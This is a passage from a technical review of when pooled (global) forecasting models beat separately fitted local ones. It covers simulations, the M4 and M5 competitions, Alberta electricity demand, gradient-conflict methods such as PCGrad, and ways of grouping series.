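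Empirical Bayes also had the lowest average error on house prices. When the predictors were close to their usual values, pooling had 16% higher error than local models, while empirical Bayes had 4% to 5% lower error. The pooling result is the opposite of the one in the simulations, so the simulated collections are not a reliable guide to when pooling works on real data.

Pesaran and colleagues conclude that empirical Bayes and forecast combinations perform best overall. The evidence is good, at least for linear models and series of this length. The theory behind the weights assumes that the series are independent or only weakly dependent. House prices in neighboring cities are not independent, but the regional and national averages in the model should account for part of the dependence. A fully Bayesian alternative, which assumes a distribution instead of estimating one, was less dependable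 because its accuracy varied a lot with the assumptions.

### Series that only roughly share a structure

A similar break-even point applies when series share only part of a model. In the shared-basis model, the transition matrix of every system combines the same k basis matrices. Modi and colleagues also examine what happens when this is only approximately true, so that each system has a deviation Dᵢ of its own:

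Aᵢ = βᵢ₁W₁ + … + βᵢₖWₖ + Dᵢ.

Let ζ² be the sum of the squared entries of all the deviations. If the joint method ignores them, its average squared error for M systems with d variables and T time steps is at most of order

k/T + d²k/(MT) + (κ + 1)ζ²/M,

leaving out logarithms. The last term is the cost of the deviations. As before, κ is a bound on the ratio between the largest and smallest variation in the inputs. If there are enough systems for the first two terms to be small, joint estimation still has a better rate than separate estimation when

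κζ²/M < d²/T,

up to a constant. The average squared deviation, ζ²/M, corresponds to τ², and the error of a separate fit, d²/T, corresponds to v. The condition is stricter than τ² < v because of κ, but it applies only to the differences that the basis cannot represent. Systems can differ greatly in their coefficients β at no extra cost. Adding more systems doesn't reduce the last term unless the new systems deviate less.

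Deviations are a serious problem for systems with a unit root because κ itself, not just its logarithm, multiplies them. For these systems, the bound on κ grows with the square of T, even without chains of variables that feed into one another. At T = 200, this would reduce the permitted deviation by a factor of tens of thousands, ignoring constants. This worst case is probably far too pessimistic, but the effects of a small deviation do accumulate in the series and eventually contaminate all the data. They do not accumulate in ordinary regression with independent data.

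Modi and colleagues tested this on simulated systems with 25 variables and 200 time steps. Each deviation had a squared size of about 6.25, twice d²/T (3.1). When every system deviated, joint estimation did worse than separate estimation, as the condition predicts even for the smallest possible κ.

They then made deviations rarer as the collection grew. In one version, each of M systems deviated with probability 1/√M, so about 14 out of 200 did. The average squared deviation was then only 0.44, and joint estimation improved. It also improved for systems with a unit root, but this took more systems.

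### When the shared function can adjust

All these comparisons assume that the shared part of the model is the same for every series. A pooled coefficient of 0.5 multiplies the last value by 0.5 even if the rest of the window clearly indicates a coefficient of 0.9. A more flexible global model can avoid this through process identification. It can do so for the drifting and zigzagging series, where τ² is 0.81 and a shared coefficient would forecast worse than local ones at any realistic series length.

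Shrinkage can be written as a function shared by all series. For any window, the function estimates a coefficient by least squares, pulls it toward the collection's average, and multiplies the last value by the result. The average and the rule for how far to pull are the same for every series, so the function needs no series-specific parameters. If the coefficients and the noise follow normal distributions, its forecast is essentially the posterior mean, which a flexible global model can learn to approximate. Such a model's accuracy depends on how uncertain the coefficient remains given the window, and this uncertainty can be far smaller than the coefficient's variance across the collection.

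## When have pooled models beaten separate ones in experiments?

The theory so far predicts that pooling will help most when series are short and follow similar processes, and that flexible global models with long windows will handle dissimilar series better than linear ones. Simulations test these predictions most cleanly, because the researcher knows which process generated each series and can change one condition at a time. Real data show whether the gains carry over to practice, but most comparisons on real data change the type of model as well as the pooling.

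### Simulations with five known processes

For *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara simulated series from five processes. The two linear ones are a third-order autoregression, which depends on the last three values, and a seasonal autoregression, which depends on the value twelve months earlier. The three nonlinear ones are the chaotic logistic map, a threshold autoregression that switches between linear rules when the series crosses a certain level, and the Mackey–Glass equation, originally a model of swings in white blood cell counts in leukemia.

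They began with one long series from each process and then cut it into 100 short ones. They also simulated collections of 100 longer series. In some collections every series followed the same process, and in others each series had its own coefficients. They averaged the results over 1,000 simulated datasets for most processes and over 100 for the threshold and Mackey–Glass processes.

The local methods were linear autoregressions and, for the threshold process, threshold models. The global methods were pooled linear regression, feed-forward and recurrent neural networks, and LightGBM, a program that fits boosted regression trees. The main error measure was the symmetric percentage error, which divides each absolute error by the average of the actual value and the forecast.

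The third-order autoregression shows the effect of pooling most clearly. With one series of 1,800 observations, a local third-order model had an error of 17.47%. After the researchers cut the series into 100 pieces of 18 observations, separate third-order models had an error of 19.53% on the same final values. A pooled regression on the pieces had an error of 17.71%, so pooling removed almost 90% of the increase in error caused by cutting up the series.

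The best local model on the short pieces had an error of 18.79% and used only two lags, although the true process has three. With 18 observations, the noise from estimating a third coefficient increased the error more than omitting it did. A local model with ten lags had an error of 32.92% on the short pieces, but on the uncut series the extra lags barely increased the error. The two-lag local model beat the pooled regression when the collection contained only a few series.

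With 180 observations per series, pooled regression barely beat the best local model. When each series had its own coefficients, the local models were more accurate. The table gives the errors for all five processes, in percent. Only errors in the same row are comparable, because the series differ between rows.

| Process | Series | Observations per series | Best local model | Pooled linear regression | Best flexible global model |
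|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-order autoregression | Same process | 18 | 18.79 | 17.71 | 18.12 |
| | Same process | 180 | 21.17 | 21.07 | 21.22 |
| | Different coefficients | 180 | 19.93 | 21.72 | 20.88 |
| Seasonal autoregression | Same process | 24 | 4.90 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| | Same process | 240 | 13.18 | 13.19 | 13.22 |
| | Different coefficients | 240 | 21.20 | 22.02 | 22.15 |
| Logistic map | Same process | 60 | 57.67 | 53.37 | 49.21 |
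| | Same process | 600 | 52.65 | 52.46 | 46.80 |
| | Different coefficients | 600 | 27.56 | 27.63 | 27.45 |
| Threshold autoregression | Same process | 60 | 22.26 | 21.21 | 20.57 |
| | Same process | 240 | 25.10 | 24.50 | 23.68 |
| | Different coefficients | 240 | 27.16 | 26.67 | 25.82 |
| Mackey–Glass | Same process | 60 | 9.22 | 7.13 | 0.89 |
| | Same process | 240 | 7.99 | 7.77 | 0.45 |
| | Different coefficients | 240 | 10.87 | 11.95 | 6.76 |

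On the seasonal series, pooling brought almost no benefit even when each series had only 24 observations. The best local model had the same form as the true process and only one coefficient, which two years of data were enough to estimate. A local model with twelve coefficients had an error of 7.69%. So a forecaster who already knows the right simple form has much less to gain from pooling than one who has to learn it from the data.

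We can use the seasonal series with different coefficients to check the break-even calculation from the previous section. The researchers drew the coefficients uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, so the best shared coefficient is about zero. Using it for every series should add about 10% to the squared error, or roughly 5% to the typical error. With 240 observations, estimating each series' coefficient separately adds far less error. The pooled regression's error was about 4% higher than the best local model's.

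On the nonlinear processes, the best flexible global model beat the best local model in every row, though by very little on the logistic maps with different coefficients. Having the right form did not always make the threshold model accurate. It was the most accurate method on a single series of 6,000 observations, with an error of 20.52%, but the least accurate on the collection with different coefficients, where it had only 240 observations of each series and its error was 29.10%.

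These comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from pooling, because the researchers didn't fit a separate neural network or boosted-tree model to each series in a collection. On a single Mackey–Glass series of 6,000 observations, boosted trees had an error of 0.59%, compared with 6.81% for a linear autoregression. That test involved no pooling, so the whole difference came from the type of model. Such a model may still need pooling to be usable when each series has only 60 observations, but the researchers didn't test this directly.

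For linear models, we can distinguish the two effects by comparing separate and pooled regressions with the same number of lags. The next table shows the change in error from pooling.

| Process | Lags | Short series, same process | Longer series, same process | Longer series, different coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-order autoregression | 3 | −9% | −0.7% | +9% |
| Seasonal autoregression | 12 | −36% | −2% | +2% |
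| Logistic map | 15 | −7% | −0.4% | +0.3% |
| Threshold autoregression | 15 | −11% | −2% | −2% |
| Mackey–Glass | 15 | −23% | −3% | +10% |

Pooling reduced the error on short series from every process. It also reduced the error on longer series from the same process, but by at most 3%. When the coefficients differed, pooling raised the error for four of the five processes. These results are strong evidence that pooling itself reduces estimation error, and that differences between series can cancel the benefit once each series is long enough.

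### Longer windows and group labels

The simulations also partly test process identification. On the third-order autoregressions with different coefficients, increasing the window from three lags to ten lowered the recurrent network's error from 21.78% to 20.88%. The pooled linear regression did not improve, as we would expect of a linear rule.

The evidence from the other flexible models is weaker. Boosted trees improved by 1.4 percentage points with the longer window, but they improved by almost as much when all the series followed the same process, so there was nothing to identify. The same was true of the feed-forward network. The recurrent network gained only 0.15 points in that setting, so its results are better evidence of process identification.

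On the seasonal series, the flexible models had a window of twelve months. No two values in that window are twelve months apart, so it gives almost no information about the seasonal coefficient. This probably explains why the feed-forward network and the boosted trees did worse than even the pooled linear regression when the coefficients differed.

Hewamalage and her coauthors also tested adding a label to the input that identified each series' group, using a mix of series from four versions of the logistic map. The label reduced the recurrent network's error from 38.27% to 36.68% and helped the other flexible models by smaller amounts. The pooled linear regression's error stayed at 38.89%, probably because a label that enters a linear model as an extra term can shift the forecasts but cannot change the coefficients on past values.

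More flexible models sometimes took much longer to train and run. On one collection of threshold series, the recurrent network took three hours, the boosted trees ten seconds and the pooled regression half a second. Fitting a separate 15-lag autoregression to each series took almost two minutes.

### Linear models on real collections

Montero-Manso and Hyndman's most striking result on real data is that a pooled linear model with 25 lags beat the local methods on 617 monthly series from the M1 competition. Those series cover subjects as different as demographics and macroeconomics, and some are strongly seasonal while others are not seasonal at all.

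Montero-Manso and Hyndman repeated the comparison on many other datasets, including cash withdrawals, electricity use, road traffic, hospital visits, Wikipedia page views, weather and pedestrian counts. With a suitable window, a global linear model had a lower error than the local benchmarks on nearly all of them. The exceptions were 72 series from a 2016 competition, most of them artificial, and just over 100 US economic indicators. Even there, it beat two of the three local methods. Both collections are small, but the linear model beat the local benchmarks on an even smaller one, COVID-19 deaths in 56 regions.

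On the monthly M3 series, the linear model did worse than the local methods only when its window had to be short enough for the shortest series. It beat them once Montero-Manso and Hyndman dropped the series that were too short for a longer window. This comparison is less clean than the one on M1, because the set of series changes with the window length.

Longer windows reduced the error on most datasets, but not smoothly. Near a multiple of the seasonal cycle, such as 12 or 24 months, the error often stopped falling or rose, then dropped once the window was slightly longer. Montero-Manso and Hyndman think the model overfits at these lengths because the collections mix seasonal and nonseasonal series. With a few more lags, the same weights can fit both kinds of series.

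Longer windows made the forecasts worse on two sets of sales data, the weekly profits from individual products at a retailer and the monthly sales of car parts. Both have many periods with no sales. A global model with a very short window beat the local methods by a wide margin on these data, and Montero-Manso and Hyndman say they have no good explanation for the pattern. The model for US economic indicators, by contrast, was most accurate with a window of nearly 400 months, or more than 30 years.

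The fitted weights give some evidence of why a single rule works so well. For monthly and quarterly data, the weights were very similar across the M1, M3, M4 and tourism collections, with large values at the seasonal lags, so the collections seem to have a lot in common despite their different subjects. A local model could hardly learn such a rule, because a regression with 40 lags needs at least 80 observations just to have as many rows as weights, and far more for reliable estimates.

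More flexible global models were usually more accurate than the linear ones. On the 23,000 yearly series of the M4 competition, a global model with squared terms, a window of twelve and 24 parameters in total had a MASE of 3.01, which would have placed second in the competition by that measure.

These results probably overstate how easily a forecaster could have beaten the local methods. Montero-Manso and Hyndman show the error at every window length, but the linear model is said to have won if it did so at some of those lengths, and a forecaster would have to choose the length before seeing the outcome. On the other hand, only the local methods were given the length of the seasonal cycle.

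Most of these tests compare different kinds of model as well as pooled and separate fitting. The exception is a laboratory experiment with a double pendulum, a chaotic system, in which the same linear autoregression was fitted to each run separately and to all the runs together. The pooled version was more accurate at most window lengths. This isolates the effect of pooling, but in very favorable conditions, because every series came from the same physical process.

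### All 100,000 M4 series in one model

Montero-Manso and Hyndman made the task much harder by pooling the entire M4 dataset. Its 100,000 series come from many fields and are measured at intervals from hourly to yearly. The shortest series limited the window to twelve observations. The table shows the MASE of one-step-ahead forecasts.

| Method | MASE |
|---|---|
| Local ARIMA | 0.762 |
| Local exponential smoothing | 0.764 |
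| Local theta method | 0.775 |
| One linear model | 0.928 |
| One linear model for each frequency | 0.856 |
| One neural network | 0.815 |
| One neural network for each frequency | 0.763 |
| One neural network with series features | 0.760 |

Without extra information, both global models were clearly less accurate than the local ones. A seasonal naive forecast would have a MASE of roughly 1, so the single linear model still improved on it with only twelve weights. The neural network was much more accurate on the mixture of series, but its error was 7% higher than ARIMA's.

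The network caught up with ARIMA when it also received the frequency of each series and features summarizing its history. Its final advantage was only 0.3%, effectively a tie, but the added inputs closed a considerable gap without giving any series its own parameters.

The network's short input window, as well as differences between the series, could explain the earlier loss. Twelve observations cover half a day of hourly data and less than two weeks of daily data, while the local methods could use the full history of each series. Features calculated from that history give the network some of the missing information, so they may help for the same reason as a longer window, by making it easier to identify the process that generated the series.

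### The M4 and M5 competitions

Forecasters learned how well pooling can work mainly from competitions. Slawek Smyl, who had won the 2016 competition with global networks, won M4 in 2018 with a hybrid that combined exponential smoothing for each series with a recurrent network trained on many series. The runner-up used pooled training to learn how much weight to give each local forecasting method for a given series.

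*The M4 Competition* (2018), the organizers' first account of the results, reports that none of the six entries based purely on machine learning beat a simple combination of statistical methods used as a benchmark, and only one beat a seasonally adjusted naive forecast. The University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions* lists the success of combined methods as the first major finding.

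This way of sorting the entries makes it hard to see what pooling contributed. A neural network fitted to one short series is a machine learning method, but it has as little data as any other local model. The winner combined pooling with local components, a new network design and an average of several models. Its success showed that pooling could be part of a winning method on very mixed data, but not how much of the gain came from pooling.

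In *Investigating the accuracy of cross-learning time series forecasting methods*, Semenoglou, Spiliotis and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly by training several neural networks on the monthly M4 series together and comparing them with traditional models fitted to each series separately. They concluded that pooling is promising, at least with suitable ways of extracting information from large and diverse datasets. That condition fits the results on the full M4 data, where a plain network did worse than separate models but one given more information did not. As in most of these studies, though, the pooled models were also of a different type from the local ones.

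The M5 competition in 2020 was a more natural setting for pooling, because all the series recorded sales at Walmart, from only ten stores and three product categories. An entry based on LightGBM won, and many other entries with pooled LightGBM models ranked near the top. According to *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, global models had by then also won all the recent forecasting contests on Kaggle, a data science competition website.

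M5 is good evidence that pooled boosted trees work well on retail data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pooling any better than M4 did. Entrants could use prices, promotions and special events as well as past sales, and boosted trees can easily combine such inputs. Zanotti's simplified versions of the leading methods also include product and store labels, which let a model learn something specific to each product, so they aren't purely global in the sense used here.

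### Retail data since M5

Many products sell nothing on most days, and forecasts for them matter mainly for deciding how much stock to hold. *Intermittent time series forecasting* (2026) compares local and global models on five datasets of this kind, evaluating quantiles as well as single-value forecasts. Demand should stay at or below the 0.95 quantile 95% of the time, so a retailer who accepts a 5% risk of running out would stock that amount.

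The global models were generally more accurate at the 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 quantiles. At the 0.99 quantile, a local method called TweedieGP was competitive but did not beat them. The results were more mixed for the root mean squared scaled error, which is similar to MASE but squares the errors. On three of the five datasets, local methods had a lower error by this measure than DLinear, a simple global linear model. So a retailer could reach different conclusions about pooling from the same data, depending on whether it needs to set stock levels or forecast average sales.

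The paper recommends global models as long as they are not too complex. On M5, however, a complex neural network called TiDE beat the local models on every measure, which the paper attributes to the large number of series, their length and the fairly steady demand. Longer series reduce the estimation error of local models, but they also provide more data for fitting a complex global model, so greater length doesn't always favor local models.

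Zanotti found that refitting global models less often hardly changed their accuracy, a practical advantage that a single accuracy comparison would miss. He varied how often ten models were refitted over a test year, using daily M4 data, M5 and a large set of weekly online sales. Even with no refitting during the year, point forecast error rose by less than 5%, and for some models it fell. The quality of prediction intervals was somewhat more sensitive to how often the models were refitted.

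Local exponential smoothing on M5 became steadily less accurate the less often it was refitted. This is plausibly because each local model is estimated from little data, so an update can change it considerably, while a few new observations barely change parameters estimated from thousands of series. Zanotti compared each model's accuracy with its own accuracy under frequent refitting, so the results do not show which model was more accurate to begin with. They do suggest that a retailer that cannot refit thousands of models every week should compare methods under the refitting schedule it will use.

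### Electricity demand in Alberta

Local models have competed best with global ones where every series is long. In *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting*, Ahmadi, Zareipour and Leung (2025) forecast electricity demand one hour ahead in 42 areas of Alberta, Canada. Some areas are residential, with strong daily cycles, while others contain oil and gas operations that use power at a steady rate.

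They fitted the same three types of model separately to each area and to all areas together. The three were ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients toward zero, and boosted trees from the programs XGBoost and LightGBM. All could use a week of past demand, the weather, the calendar and market prices. The table gives the average absolute error as a percentage of each area's peak demand, and the average percentage error.

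| Model | Error relative to peak, separate | Error relative to peak, pooled | Percentage error, separate | Percentage error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 2.14 | 2.19 | 7.01 | 6.86 |
| XGBoost | 2.35 | 2.28 | 12.86 | 13.11 |
| LightGBM | 2.35 | 2.28 | 12.80 | 11.57 |

When error was measured relative to peak demand, pooling made ridge regression slightly less accurate and the boosted trees slightly more accurate. Separate ridge regressions were the most accurate overall. We would roughly expect this with several years of hourly data, because a regularized linear model then has little estimation error left for pooling to remove, while boosted trees are more complex and can still benefit from more data.

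The differences are small, however, and the choice of error measure can reverse them. Pooling improved ridge regression's average percentage error but worsened XGBoost's. Only LightGBM improved on both measures. The measures can disagree because percentage errors give a lot of weight to hours when demand is low.

Ahmadi and colleagues explain the contrast by arguing that pooling weakens ridge regression and strengthens boosted trees when demand patterns shift, as happened during the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2023 wildfires. They reason that boosted trees, unlike linear models, cannot extrapolate beyond the values in their training data, so the trees benefit from seeing a wider range of conditions in other areas.

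The paper's own figures give only limited support to the idea that pooling helps mainly by exposing models to a wider range of conditions. Pooling reduced LightGBM's error by 4.9% in areas with stable demand and by 2.1% in areas where demand had shifted. For XGBoost, the reductions were 4.7% and 0.4%. Pooling made ridge regression less accurate, slightly more so in the stable areas. If exposure to a wider range of conditions were the main benefit, we would expect the tree models to gain most where demand had shifted.

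Peak hours matter most to a grid operator, and global ridge and LightGBM models generally forecast monthly peak demand more accurately than local ones. Peaks are rare, so even a long series contains few of them, and series from other areas can supply more examples. On the more homogeneous series from the GEFCom2017 energy forecasting competition, global models matched or beat local ones.

*Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) describes a similar problem at individual points on a power grid, where demand can differ greatly between points. As a compromise, it tries one global model for each group of series.

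Comparing newer neural networks requires care because a model presented as global may still have parameters for each series. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) identifies several such models, including TimeMixer, which has learnable parameters for each series in the part that rescales the data, and Crossformer, which has a learned vector for each series. To make comparisons fair, the paper removes these components to create purely global versions and adds similar ones to models that lack them. Otherwise, a benchmark gain that comes from series-specific parameters can be wrongly attributed to a new network design.

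### Conditions that recur

For linear models, series length explains much of the difference between studies. Pooling reduced the error in every simulation with short series. It also reduced the average error for US house prices and consumer prices, where each model had 60 observations of each series. In Alberta, with thousands of observations per area, pooling raised the error of ridge regression by about 2%. But the pooled linear model also did well on long hourly series of electricity use and traffic, so length alone does not determine whether pooling helps.

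The point at which pooling stops helping depends on the type of model. On the same Alberta data, pooling lowered the error of boosted trees by about 3%. Complex models need more data before fitting them separately becomes competitive, and a global version can also adapt its forecasts to each series using the recent values in its input window. This is why the recurrent network lost much less accuracy than the pooled regression when the simulated autoregressions differed. But it was still less accurate than simple local models of the right form, so flexibility reduced the harm from differences between series without eliminating it.

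Global models also tended to fail when they lacked information that the local methods had. A window of twelve observations was too short for the seasonal simulations with different coefficients and for the full M4 data. Longer windows helped on M1, and adding series features made the global models as accurate as the local ones on M4. A poor result for a global model with a short window is therefore weak evidence against pooling.

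The size of the benefit is harder to establish. When researchers fitted the same type of model to long real series both pooled and separately, as in Alberta, the average errors relative to peak demand differed by only 2% to 3%. The largest reported advantages come from comparisons between simple local models and complex global ones. Pooling probably accounts for part of those advantages, because many of the complex models would overfit a single short series. But few experiments also fit the complex models separately, so it is hard to tell how large that part is.

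## When does joint training hurt, and which series should share a model?

Negative transfer occurs when a task's forecasts are worse after joint training than after training on that task alone. We can test for it by fitting the same type of model both ways and comparing the errors on new data for each series. Averaging the errors over all the series can hide the problem. In Pesaran and colleagues' forecasts of consumer prices, pooling did best on average but made the forecasts worse for more than half of the components.

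The joint and separate models also need equally careful tuning. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) simulated researchers who each try only three learning rates. The best result varied six to seven times as much with the choice of rates as between repeated runs with the same settings. A joint model can therefore look harmful or helpful just because someone tuned one side better, and repeating the runs with new random seeds will not reveal this.

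*Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) lists three contributors to negative transfer in neural networks: tasks that need different representations, conflicting gradients, and unequal amounts of data. These problems have different remedies.

### Too little shared capacity

Suppose that umbrella sales follow rainfall exactly and pencil sales follow school enrolment exactly, and that the two inputs are uncorrelated and each have a variance of one. A network compresses them into a single shared feature, with a separate output for each product. If the feature is rainfall alone, the squared error is 0 for umbrellas and 1 for pencils. If it mixes the inputs equally, the error is 0.5 for each. No mixture brings the sum of the two errors below 1, so changing the mixture to improve one product's forecast worsens the other's. Two separate networks with one feature each, or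 a joint network with two features, would have no error.

Xin and colleagues found that extra capacity eases this competition. They trained networks to translate English into both French and Chinese, and made them up to four times as deep. The deeper networks achieved better trade-offs between the two languages, whatever weight each language received.

A purely global forecasting model also needs capacity for process identification.

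### Gradients that point in opposing directions

The gradient of a loss gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and training takes small steps in the opposite direction. Two tasks' gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, because a small step in the direction that reduces one task's loss fastest then increases the other's.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient is (4, 0) for pencils and (−1, 1) for umbrellas. The inner product of the two gradients is −4. Ordinary training adds them to get (3, 1). A small step of size t against this sum lowers the pencil loss by 12t but raises the umbrella loss by 2t.

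Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed an algorithm called PCGrad that removes the conflicting part. When two gradients g₁ and g₂ conflict, it replaces g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂,

and changes g₂ in the same way, using the original g₁. In the example, the pencil gradient becomes (2, 2) and the umbrella gradient becomes (0, 1). Their sum is (2, 3), and a step against it lowers the pencil loss by 8t and the umbrella loss by t. With more than two tasks, PCGrad compares each gradient with the others in random order. It leaves gradients that do not conflict unchanged.

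In this example the total loss falls by 9t with PCGrad and by 10t without it, so PCGrad slightly slows overall progress. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that conflict does no harm by itself, but argue that it does when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. A full step then improves the task with the larger gradient less than that gradient predicts, and harms the other task more than its gradient predicts.

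Changing the gradients cannot resolve some conflicts. If the drifting and zigzagging series share one coefficient and it is currently zero, the two kinds of series produce gradients of equal size and opposite sign, and PCGrad would reduce both to zero. The coefficient would stay at zero, which is already the best shared value. More generally, two tasks' gradients always cancel at the minimum of their total loss, so we should expect conflict at any compromise, and it does not show that training has gone wrong.

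### Large and long series

When series share one coefficient, least squares sets it to a weighted average of their separate coefficients. Each weight is proportional to the number of observations times the average squared input. Two equally long series with coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8 and inputs of the same size therefore get a shared coefficient of 0.5. If we record the second series in units that make its values ten times as large, its weight rises a hundredfold and the shared coefficient becomes 0.79. If the second series instead has ten times as many observations, the shared coefficient is 0.75. Rescaling the series corrects for differences in units, but correcting for differences in length requires weighting the series or sampling them more evenly.

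The scaling experiment by Montero-Manso and Hyndman gives an idea of how much this matters on real data. They trained one network on the raw series and another on the rescaled series together with their scales. Both networks had the same information, so the main difference was how much each series counted in the loss. The second network's MASE was 5.2% lower, although its plain absolute error was almost the same. They explain that series with large values had too much influence on the unscaled network, but part of the gain could also come from networks training more easily on rescaled inputs.

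### Do gradient adjustments beat plain training?

Yu and colleagues reported large gains from PCGrad, including an improvement of more than 30 percentage points on a set of simulated robot tasks. Many similar methods followed, but two studies from 2022 questioned whether any of them were needed.

Xin and colleagues compared PCGrad and four other methods with the simplest alternative, a weighted sum of the losses with weights fixed in advance. They varied the weights to find the best achievable trade-offs between two translation tasks. When the tasks were English to French and English to Chinese, every specialised method reached one of these trade-offs, so a suitable choice of fixed weights could match it. In most runs, the methods' task weights hardly changed during training. Computing a separate gradient for each task also cut the speed from about 12 training steps per second to 5. A network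 four times as deep, trained with fixed weights, ran at about that slower speed and was more accurate.

The specialised methods compared even less favorably when one language had little data. For French and Romanian, with 41 million and 0.6 million training examples, a fixed weighting of about 30 to 70 gave the best test results on both languages. The specialised methods weighted the languages almost equally and did significantly worse.

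Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, went further by not tuning the loss weights at all. They found that adding up the losses matched or beat the specialised methods, provided the network had standard regularisation. They suggest that many of these methods work partly as regularisers. Xin and colleagues think instead that the methods pick different points on the same trade-off curve, and that earlier studies tuned their baselines too little. Under either explanation, much of the methods' reported advantage came from weak baselines.

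*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad depends on its random ordering to work well, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient is not always right.

Researchers have not settled the matter, but recent work puts more emphasis on limiting computation. *AutoScale* (2025) returns to fixed weights and chooses them using measures such as gradient conflict and differences in gradient size. *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) still calls gradient adjustment the more principled approach, but describes a competitive method that needs no more computation per step than plain training. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (October 2026) reported that a new method requiring no extra computation matched or beat gradient adjustment on pairs of tasks with little conflict. The method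 also beat equal weights, an easier baseline than the tuned weights that Xin and colleagues used. For a forecaster, the sensible default is to rescale the series, tune plain training well and try a larger model before adjusting gradients.

### A multi-task method for linear forecasting

Nochumsohn, Zisling and Azencot (2025), in *A Multi-Task Learning Approach to Linear Multivariate Forecasting*, applied these ideas to forecasting. They treated the series in a multivariate dataset as tasks and started from linear models that forecast each series from its own past with shared weights. For a window x, a target y and weights θ, the gradient of the squared error is

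2x(x · θ − y).

The window determines the line along which the gradient lies, and the forecast error affects the gradient's length. Series whose windows are strongly correlated should therefore conflict less, and the researchers confirmed this by counting conflicts during training. The same applies to strong negative correlation, because if one series is the mirror image of another, both the window and the error change sign and the gradient stays the same.

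Their method, MTLinear, groups series whose absolute correlation exceeds a threshold and fits a separate linear model to each group. It also divides each squared error by a power of the average errors for that series and horizon, so that hard-to-forecast series do not dominate. The table shows the average squared error on five of their datasets, using DLinear, a linear model. The two ETT datasets come from electricity transformers.

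| Dataset | Plain training | PCGrad | Error weighting only | Grouping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 | 0.406 | 0.411 | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| ETTm2 | 0.323 | 0.302 | 0.284 | 0.323 | 0.284 |
| Exchange rates | 0.309 | 0.325 | 0.278 | 0.312 | 0.289 |
| Weather | 0.267 | 0.266 | 0.264 | 0.239 | 0.238 |
| Influenza | 2.728 | 2.443 | 2.234 | 2.769 | 2.234 |

Nearly all the gain on the weather data came from grouping, and all the gain on ETTm2 and influenza came from error weighting. Grouping alone made the influenza and exchange-rate forecasts slightly worse. PCGrad clearly helped on two datasets and hurt on two. A linear model's loss is convex, and Xin and colleagues show that for convex losses no algorithm can achieve a better trade-off in training loss than well-chosen fixed weights. PCGrad's gains here probably came from changing how much each series counted, or from stopping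 before training had converged.

The better version of MTLinear had a lower average squared error across the nine datasets than two transformer models, PatchTST and iTransformer, but only because of the influenza data. Errors on that dataset are several times larger than on any other, so they dominate the average. With influenza included, the averages are 0.550 for MTLinear, 0.584 for PatchTST and 0.610 for iTransformer. Without it, the order reverses, with 0.37 for MTLinear, 0.35 for PatchTST and 0.34 for iTransformer.

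Correlation is also an imperfect guide to which series should share a model, because it measures whether series move together, not whether they follow the same dynamics. For example, two independent autoregressive series that each have a coefficient of 0.9 are uncorrelated, but the same forecasting function is ideal for both.

### What grouping costs

Fitting one model per group is a compromise between local and global modelling. Suppose we divide K series into P groups of equal size and choose a function for each group from a class of size |H|. There are |H|ᴾ combinations, so Montero-Manso and Hyndman's upper bound on the generalisation gap becomes

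√[ (P log|H| + log(2/δ)) / 2NK ].

This is the bound for a global model when P = 1 and for local models when P = K. For the retailer with 1,000 products and 25 parameters per model, the bound is 0.11 with one group, 0.33 with ten and 0.75 with fifty. Ten models with 25 parameters each have the same bound as one model with 250 parameters, so splitting a collection is another way to make a global method more complex, like adding lags or nonlinear terms.

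Similarity between series affects this bound, like the earlier ones, only through the in-sample error, and Montero-Manso and Hyndman use this to define relatedness. If two ways of dividing a collection produce the same number of groups of equal size, the one with the lower in-sample error has the more related groups. Relatedness therefore depends on the model and the error measure.

The bound assumes that we choose the groups before looking at the data. Montero-Manso and Hyndman expect a worst-case bound for data-driven groups to be useless because there are so many ways to divide a collection. But if the number of groups is fixed, allowing for data-driven choices loosens the bound only moderately. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign 1,000 products to ten groups, which adds 1,000 × log 10, or about 2,300, to the 11,100 already in the numerator for the ten models. This raises the bound from 0.33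 to 0.37. Choosing a group adds only 2.3 to the numerator per product, compared with 133 for fitting a local model with three parameters.

### Ways to choose the groups

Forecasters most often group series by judgement, using subject, units or frequency. This requires no fitting and can help a lot when the categories matter. For example, training a separate network for each frequency brought the error on the full M4 data down to the level of local models. But a product series may follow the same rule as a tourism series and a different rule from another product in its department.

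Another option is to compute features of each series, such as its mean, variability or autocorrelation, and let an algorithm group series with similar values. These features may not matter for forecasting.

Grouping series by the coefficients of their local models is more direct, since series with the same coefficients can share a linear model without losing accuracy. It works poorly on short series, whose estimated coefficients are mostly noise. In the earlier example with 50 observations per series and a true standard deviation of 0.05, sampling error accounted for about six-sevenths of the variance of the estimates, so groups based on them would mainly reflect that error.

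Ahmadi and colleagues had more than a decade of hourly data for each area of Alberta, so noise was less of a problem. They argue that the right grouping depends on the type of model. A linear model applies the same coefficients to every series, so they grouped areas with similar local coefficients. Boosted trees in effect average past outcomes from similar situations, so they benefit from a large and varied pool. For trees, the researchers grouped individual windows instead of whole areas, weighting inputs by their importance in the global model, so one area's forecasts can come from different models at different times.

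The table shows the average absolute error as a percentage of peak demand.

| Model | Separate | Pooled | Areas grouped by coefficients | Windows grouped by weighted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 2.14 | 2.19 | 2.15 | 2.19 |
| XGBoost | 2.35 | 2.28 | 2.26 | 2.23 |
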